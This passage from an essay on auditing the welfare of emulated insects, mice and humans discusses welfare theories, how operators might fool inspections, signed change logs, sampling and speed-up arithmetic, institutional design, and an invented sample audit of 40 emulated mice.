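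On the third view, an animal fares well if it can live according to its nature, or *telos*. John Webster, a veterinary scientist whom Sandøe and colleagues quote, calls this "the pigness of a pig". He thinks feelings can't be all that matters, because breeding blind hens would be wrong even if they suffered less. By his standard, a mouse that has lost the urge to dig would also fare badly.

But it is unclear whether the altered animal's nature counts or that of its ancestors. A hen bred to be blind arguably has a different nature from a sighted hen, so life in the dark may not violate it. The philosopher Bernard Rollin, who did much to popularise the idea of telos, sees nothing wrong with changing an animal's nature to make it happier, as long as this doesn't harm others or the environment. Defenders of natural living could still compare the hen with her wild ancestors. Sandøe and colleagues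 reply that these defenders haven't explained why a change should matter morally if it doesn't matter to any animal or person.

In *The opposite of human enhancement*, Thompson (2008) looks for the explanation in the people who redesign an animal. According to *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"*, he suggests that the project displays vices such as arrogance and coldness. That could be a good reason to refuse an operator permission, but it doesn't show that the redesigned animal is worse off.

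The feeling view therefore gives the best case for counting a redesign as better welfare, but the case is weaker in practice for emulations. Farmers are tempted to breed animals that suffer less in poor housing because better housing is expensive and no known system prevents all the harm. An operator can usually give an emulated mouse virtual bedding for almost nothing, so there would rarely be a good reason to remove its wish to dig instead.

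Breeders make new animals, whereas an operator can edit an existing one. Sandøe and colleagues argue that breeding a hen to be blind takes nothing away from her, since she never had sight and would not have existed otherwise. They accept that someone who believed in animal rights would object to blinding a sighted hen. Editing an emulated mouse that is already running is more like blinding the sighted hen. An operator might try to avoid this objection by stopping the mouse and starting an edited copy as a "new" animal, so an auditor should treat that too as a change to the same mouse.

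### How an operator could get round an input audit

An auditor who inspected only the mouse's cage could not be misled by an edited gait. But the operator could meet the wording of the standard without providing what it was meant to secure. If the standard required a shelter in every cage, the operator could put one behind a gap too narrow for the mouse. If it required bedding ten centimetres deep, the operator could add bedding that looked right but that the mouse's paws could not move. A farmer could try similar tricks, but building a useless shelter in a barn takes work, and an inspector would probably notice it.

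The operator could also show the auditor a different environment from the one in use. Farmers can tidy up before a visit, but they can't keep a second, better farm with the same cows in it. An operator could store a model cage with deep bedding and open it whenever an auditor asked, while the working copies stayed on bare wire. The auditor's measurements of the model cage would be accurate, but they wouldn't describe the working copies' usual conditions. The operator could also move running copies into the model cage for the inspection and move them back afterwards.

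To prevent this, the auditor would have to confirm that the environment under inspection is connected to the running emulation and was connected before the inspection. Checking the wording more strictly would not be enough.

### Records, samples and a reference copy

A signed record of software changes would help an auditor check what the operator had changed before the audit. Each time the operator changed anything, a program would calculate a fingerprint of the new version, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character of the code. The operator would sign the entry electronically and send it to the auditor at once. If each entry also contained the fingerprint of the previous one, nobody could later delete or backdate an entry without being detected.

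Signatures show who made an entry and that it hasn't changed since, but the entry could still be false or incomplete. An operator could log one version and run another. The auditor would need to compare the record with the software in memory without relying on a program that the operator could alter. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's suggestion that encryption or tamper-resistant hardware could protect emulated people from interference. Such hardware could also report which version was running. But encryption that kept intruders out of an emulated person's mind might also keep the auditor out, and the emulated person might reasonably want that privacy.

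The auditor should also examine running copies without warning. Software can switch environments in a fraction of a second, so a surprise visit would be no surprise if the operator had to approve access first. The hardware would have to save the state of randomly chosen copies before telling the operator which ones. If a fraction $p$ of the copies are in poor conditions, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is approximately

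$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of all copies are in poor conditions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one copy in 10,000 is badly off, the chance falls to about 3%. An auditor who samples this way would therefore find widespread neglect but would probably miss a single tormented copy in a large population.

Sampling also misses copies that are not on the register. Chomanski suggests monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories, and an auditor could use the same method on a known laboratory. If the register listed 200 copies but the computers used enough power for 300, the operator would have to explain the difference.

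The auditor would need an unmodified reference copy to interpret any changes. Suppose the modified mouse walks normally on wire and the reference mouse limps. The auditor could give both the same signals and look for where their activity first differs. If they differ only in the final step to movement, the operator has probably hidden the limp. If the modified mouse never receives the signals from its paws, the operator may have relieved its pain. A difference deep in the brain model would suggest a redesign, but would not show whether the mouse had stopped minding the pain or still minded it without showing it.

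The reference should be the original version. Otherwise an operator could make a large change through a series of small ones, each too slight to fail a comparison with the previous version. Someone other than the operator should keep the original. The reference mouse might suffer on the wire, so the auditor should first check whether existing recordings would answer the question.

### A thousand times normal speed

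How often an auditor should do all this depends on how fast the emulation runs. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, notes that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

Suppose an operator runs an emulated mouse at 1,000 times normal speed, together with its body and environment, and an auditor visits every 30 days. Between visits, the mouse lives through

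$$30 \text{ days} \times 1{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 82 \text{ years}$$

This is about 40 times as long as a laboratory mouse usually lives. If an update made the wire floor more painful at a random moment between visits, the mouse would endure it for an average of 41 years before the auditor came back.

If the mouse's emulation kept running during a 7.7-hour inspection, the time Welfare Quality takes for 200 cows, nearly eleven months would pass for the mouse.

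If the standard allows at most a time $\tau$ between checks, measured in the emulation's time, and the emulation runs $r$ times faster than normal, the auditor must check at least once every $\tau/r$ of real time. For this mouse, the equivalent of a monthly visit is one every 43 minutes, and the equivalent of a daily check is one every 86 seconds.

No human inspector could keep that up, so a program would have to do the routine checks and call a person when something looked wrong. If that person took an hour to read the alert and decide what to do, almost six weeks would pass for the mouse. The program could slow the mouse to normal speed as soon as it raised an alert, so that an hour's delay lasted only an hour for the mouse. A regulator could also forbid operators to run emulations faster than auditors can check them, but this would remove much of the benefit of running them fast, and operators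 would probably resist it.

### Who should do the checking?

The operator controls almost everything an emulation needs, and Chomanski thinks this makes emulations exceptionally vulnerable. He starts by defining one being as vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish and can get it only from that other being, which is free to withhold it. He adds that vulnerability comes in degrees and falls as the number of independent providers rises.

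Chomanski agrees that society would need to vet operators, monitor them and punish abuse, but he doubts that a single authority would do this well, because officials have interests of their own and industries can capture the bodies that license them. He cites studies that found no benefit to children from investigations by child protection services. He also notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats, mice and farm animals, so extending it to emulations might leave an emulated mouse without protection.

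Under his alternative, emulated people could earn money and pay one of several competing protection agencies to monitor their welfare. They could switch if their agency did a poor job, so agencies would have a financial reason to find and stop abuse. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, and governments would then compete for their taxes.

A customer must be able to recognise bad service and leave, and an operator who can edit minds threatens both abilities. An emulated person might praise a useless agency because the operator had edited her to trust it. She could not move to another provider unless the operator released her data, and even then the operator might keep a copy that was as vulnerable as before. Competition would work only if someone first protected her from editing, for example by giving her legal control of the hardware, as Sandberg proposes. That protection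 would have to come from the kind of authority that Chomanski distrusts.

Several institutions could still help if they checked the same operator instead of competing for the same customer. Two agencies could each hold a reference copy of the emulation and receive the signed records, so the operator would have to deceive or bribe both. This would cost more than a single audit and create two more places from which someone could steal a copy.

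Chomanski accepts that animals could not buy protection, so he suggests letting other people sue their operators and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but as he concedes, it would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place. Insurers might limit that problem, since they would have their own reasons to supervise the operators they cover. He also fears that governments might attract research by narrowing their definition of abuse, and he says he isn't sure how to solve this. If a government defined abuse by its visible signs, operators could comply especially easily by editing the mouse.

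## Which measures should lead for different kinds of emulation

Nobody has published a ranking of welfare measures for emulations. Two proposals come close. Saad and Bradley, in *Digital suffering*, want operators to monitor digital minds for signs of suffering, and Sandberg wants people to treat an emulated animal like the living one. Any ranking for an emulated insect, mouse or human is therefore an inference, partly from farm audits and partly from how the software works.

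### Inputs, outcomes or both

The best argument for putting inputs first is that they are verifiable, so two auditors who read the same log should agree on what the emulation received. A regulator could also enforce an input standard from the first day by borrowing the rules for the living animal. The main objection is that exact readings are of little use until someone knows what the emulation needs, which can only be learned from outcomes. Even on farms, where researchers have studied cows' needs for decades, inputs predicted herd welfare only moderately well.

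Someone who puts outcomes first can reply that inputs matter only through their effects. Nesting material does nothing for a mouse that can't feel it, and neither does a perfect cage for a mouse whose pain circuits are constantly active. Outcome measures could reveal both problems even if nobody had thought to list them. Saad and Bradley's strategy is the published proposal closest to this position.

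Outcome measures may not show what they seem to show. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a virtual body already programmed to balance and walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour. *Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper, claims that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, whereas a duplicate would also have the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. If experience requires a duplicate, ordinary software might show a marker of pain without any pain. That doubt applies equally to resource-based measures, but the problem with pre-programmed bodies counts against outcome measures in particular.

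A third option is to mix the two, as current farm and zoo protocols do. Mc Gill, Bueno and Anderson (2025) adapted Welfare Quality for captive chimpanzees in *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol*. They collected 101 possible indicators from 164 papers and preferred animal-based ones where they could find good ones, but they ended up with 14 animal-based and 16 resource-based indicators. Four of the twelve criteria have no animal-based indicator. The best argument for a mixture is that auditors can choose whichever measure works for each criterion. For example, testing a chimpanzee for dehydration would take a blood sample, so Mc Gill and colleagues check the water points instead.

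That reason for using inputs would mostly disappear with emulations. If the model includes the concentration of the blood, an auditor can read it without touching the animal. A mixed protocol for emulations could therefore use more outcome measures than the chimpanzee protocol does, provided someone validates them first.

The main objection to mixing resource-based and outcome-based measures is that it can obscure which measure determines the result, as happened with drinkers in Welfare Quality. An auditor of emulations could avoid this by not adding the scores together. The operator would have to meet a minimum standard for resources, and could still fail on the emulation's outcomes. This seems the most defensible position, but auditors would still have to decide which kind of evidence to trust more when the two conflict, and that depends on the emulation.

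### A partial insect model

Eon Systems' virtual fly, which largely lacks hunger, arousal and learning, is the closest existing example of an insect model without internal states. As Eon acknowledges, a living fly responds differently to the same sugar depending on such states.

Outcome measures would reveal very little about this fly because its body is pre-programmed. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the arena may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible option at any moment, in which case its choices are not evidence of its preferences. The glowing neurons in Eon's video aren't useful evidence either, because they belong to the vision model, which hardly affects the fly's behavior.

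Inputs should therefore lead, but only as a precaution. The rules should limit how strongly and for how long the operator may activate neurons that signal damage, and how many copies may run at once. These limits would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to interpret the fly's behaviour. A standard for food would be pointless, because the fly never gets hungry.

Mineault, replying to a suggestion that people were torturing virtual flies, says the flies are not conscious. This is easy to believe of the brain model in Eon's fly, which gives every neuron the same properties and scales every connection by a single number that its makers found by trial and error. It may be harder to believe of later models. The newest wiring diagram of a male fly includes the nerve cord, which Mineault calls a potential game changer because it could let a simulated brain control a virtual body.

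An auditor would need records of changes to the model as supporting evidence, since the audit should change as soon as somebody adds hunger or learning. The operator can test for hunger by letting the fly feed for as long as a hungry living fly would, then offering it sugar again. If it responds just as eagerly as before, the model has no working satiety. The auditor also needs to know whether the fly's behaviour depends on the brain model at all, which the operator can check by replacing the model with a random network.

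If the fly fails these tests, the auditor should give no verdict rather than a pass. A pass would suggest that the fly is faring well, when there is little reason to think that it fares well or badly.

### A high-fidelity mouse

Eon's planned mouse emulation would have 70 million neurons, according to The Decoder. If this or another emulation closely reproduced a mouse's brain, including the chemical signals behind hunger and fear, outcome-based measures should lead in its audit, with functional markers and choice tests as the main evidence.

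High fidelity would also make inputs more trustworthy, which is a good reason to start with the standards for laboratory mice before any outcome data exist. But those standards don't cover resets or changes of speed, and checking them can't reveal a software fault that causes pain in a well-housed mouse. Once auditors have tested the outcome measures, they should use inputs as secondary evidence, mainly to find out why a mouse is doing badly.

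The auditor would first need strong evidence of fidelity, and the field has no agreed standard for it. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest combining tests of whether an emulation predicts neural activity, behaves realistically in a virtual body and responds correctly when someone interferes with particular neurons. They also describe an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An audit couldn't rely on that test alone, because welfare depends on what goes on inside the animal, which the test doesn't examine.

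Interfering with neurons is important because models with quite different settings can produce the same activity in ordinary conditions. If researchers activate one neuron in a living brain and record how others respond, they can check whether the emulation responds in the same way. They could do this for only a small part of the brain, since current methods can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain. Auditors should therefore insist that the recordings include circuits for pain, fear and reward, even if the makers would prefer to demonstrate the visual cortex.

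Chemical signalling is harder to check. Zanichelli and colleagues count validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of substances that adjust how neural circuits work, so the evidence is probably thinnest for hunger and mood, which matter a great deal for welfare. If auditors can't show that those systems work properly, they should treat reassuring markers as weak evidence and keep the input standard strict.

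### A human emulation that can speak

An emulated woman could tell an auditor that her room was too noisy or that she had felt anxious since the last update. Her reports should be the leading measure because she would know about problems that nobody else had thought of. They could not prove that she had feelings, but no other measure could either.

The operator should give the emulation whatever she needs to report honestly, including at least a private channel to the auditor and regular contact with people who don't work for the operator. The auditor should also check the signals from her virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over how much of the original body an emulation needs. Some people argue that hormones and other body chemistry shape temperament, while others reply that people can lose limbs and organs without losing their identity or memories. Even if the second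 group is right about identity, wrong hormone signals could still make her feel dreadful.

Functional markers could support an emulated person's reports, but the auditor should ask her permission before reading the markers. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could gain fairly easy access to an emulated person's memories and mental states. The auditor should investigate if she complains, even if the markers look normal, or if the markers indicate strong distress, even if she says she is fine. This would waste some time on false alarms, but the auditor would be less likely to leave her in distress.

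Before relying on the emulated woman's reports, the auditor should compare her with the original person. Linssen and Koene propose testing, among other things, whether she can retrieve specific personal memories. A scan that missed some connections between neurons could erase or distort these memories. They also warn that a low-fidelity emulation could be prone to mental disorders, including some that no biological human has had. Her misery might therefore come from a flaw in the emulation, even if she blames her room.

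The auditor also needs evidence that what the emulated woman says depends on her current state. With her agreement, the operator could vary the warmth of her virtual bath without telling her when, and see whether her descriptions change to match. The auditor should also be able to confirm from change records that nobody trained her to sound content.

An emulated person might ask the operator to switch her off. Linssen and Koene compare this to euthanasia if she is suffering and her backups are destroyed as well, and they expect operators to have different rules about it. An auditor couldn't decide whether to grant the request, but could check that someone independent had received it.

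The table summarises what the evidence seems to support in each case. These are inferences, not published recommendations.

| Emulation | What should lead | What should support it | Fidelity evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial insect model | precautionary limits on inputs | change records | whether the brain model controls the body, and whether it has any internal states |
| High-fidelity mouse | functional markers and choice tests | signals received, housing standards, change records | activity and responses to interference that match living mice, especially in circuits for pain, fear and reward |
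| Human who can speak | her own reports | functional markers, body signals, private contact with auditors, change records | a match with the original person, and reports that change with her state |

### When both checks make the same mistake

An auditor who checks both inputs and outcomes might expect each check to catch what the other misses. Some invented numbers illustrate when this works. Suppose welfare is poor in 20% of emulations, an input check misses 40% of those cases, and an outcome check misses 10% of them. Each check also wrongly fails 10% of the emulations that are doing well.

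Let $p$ be the share of emulations with poor welfare, $m$ the share of those that a check misses, and $f$ the share of good cases that it wrongly fails. Among the emulations that pass, the share with poor welfare is

$$R = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

For the input check, this gives

$$R_{\text{input}} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.80} = 10\%$$

and for the outcome check

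$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 2.7\%$$

If the two checks make their mistakes independently, both miss a poor case only 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1). A good case passes both 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so

$$R_{\text{both}} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.04}{0.2 \times 0.04 + 0.8 \times 0.81} = \frac{0.008}{0.656} \approx 1.2\%$$

Using both checks therefore looks very effective, although together they wrongly fail 19% of the good cases instead of 10%.

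Now suppose that 30% of the emulations are unfaithful, both among those faring well and among those faring badly, and that each check misses 90% of the poor cases among the unfaithful ones. Both checks could fail because both compare the emulation with a healthy animal. If an emulated mouse has a fault in its pain circuits, its cage may send it all the signals that suit a healthy mouse, and its distress may produce none of the markers that researchers found in healthy mice.

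The share of poor cases that each check misses is now an average over faithful and unfaithful emulations:

$$m_{\text{input}} = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.55$$

$$m_{\text{outcome}} = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$$

To find how often both checks miss a poor case, the auditor has to multiply their miss rates separately for each group before averaging. Assuming that the checks are otherwise independent, this gives

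$$m_{\text{both}} = 0.7 \times (0.4 \times 0.1) + 0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.9) = 0.271$$

The second row of results uses these values in the formula for $R$, with the same rates of wrongly failing good cases as before.

| Share of passing emulations with poor welfare | Input check | Outcome check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emulations faithful | 10% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% unfaithful | 13.3% | 8.6% | 7.7% |

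The shared cause of error removes most of the gain from adding the input check to the outcome check. Without that cause, adding the input check cuts the share of poor cases by more than half, from 2.7% to 1.2%, but when the cause is present, the share falls only from 8.6% to 7.7%. Out of 1,000 emulations, about 54 with poor welfare would pass both checks, and about 49 of those would be unfaithful.

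A third welfare check with the same weakness would not help much. If it were as good as the outcome check, it would only lower the share of passing cases with poor welfare to about 7.1%. If the auditor instead kept the original two checks but first tested fidelity, and that test removed 80% of the unfaithful emulations without rejecting any faithful ones, the share would fall to about 3.0%.

Real fidelity tests would have higher error rates than this, and nobody knows how much higher. The calculation still gives a good reason to test fidelity before welfare. Emulations that fail the fidelity test may be among those suffering most, so an operator should not keep running them just because they no longer count towards the audit's results.

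### A sample audit of an emulated mouse

Suppose a laboratory runs 40 copies of one emulated mouse, each in its own virtual cage with nesting material. The laboratory, procedure and results are invented to show how the steps fit together.

1. **Fidelity.** The auditor compares the emulation with recordings from living mice that its makers didn't use to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar benchmark for zebrafish, which gives a model 10 seconds of neural activity and scores how well it predicts the next 30 seconds in over 70,000 neurons. That benchmark uses only one reading per second, so the mouse would need a faster version. The emulation's errors should be no larger than the differences between repeated recordings from living mice. The auditor then has the operator activate selected neurons, weakly and briefly if they might cause pain, and compares the responses with those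 of living mice. The operator also runs the emulation again with its calculations in smaller time steps. Linssen and Koene explain that overly large steps can make neurons fire together artificially, so a pattern that disappears in the second run was probably an error. If the emulation failed any of these tests, the auditor would stop without a verdict and ask the operator to pause all 40 copies. This one passes.

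2. **Received input.** The auditor reads the signals that reached each copy's sensory neurons over a full day of the mouse's time, including signals about hunger and body temperature. The log shows that the paws register the nesting material but that the skin receives no warmth from it. The operator has to correct this before the audit continues. Otherwise, a mouse that ignored its nest might seem not to want one.

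3. **Functional markers.** The auditor has chosen in advance which patterns of activity to look for, using studies of pain and fear in living mice. Because an average could hide a few badly affected copies, the auditor examines each one. In 37 copies, the readings are within the normal range for a comfortable mouse. The other three show a pattern that accompanies fear. The input log offers a possible explanation, since the operator had paused those three overnight and resumed them in unfamiliar cages.

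4. **Choice tests.** To find out whether the move matters to the mice, the auditor runs a small number of paired copies. Each can press a lever to return to its old cage, but half the copies start there already and half start in an unfamiliar one. The auditor compares how hard they work with how hard they work for food, after checking that they get hungry and can remember what the lever does. The copies in unfamiliar cages work almost as hard to get home as they do for food, while the others soon ignore the lever. The auditor therefore requires the operator to resume every mouse in the cage where it was paused.

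5. **Change records.** The operator handed over the signed record of software changes before the audit began, but the record is most useful now that the auditor knows which readings need explaining. It shows that an update nine days earlier had weakened activity in the fear circuits of 37 copies. The operator had paused the other three at the time, so they missed the update. The unfamiliar cages may still have frightened those three, as the choice tests suggest, but the normal readings in the other 37 are no longer reassuring. The auditor runs the original version of the mouse in one of their cages and finds the same fear pattern there too. The 37 copies don't pass, and the operator has to find out what in the cages is frightening the original mouse.
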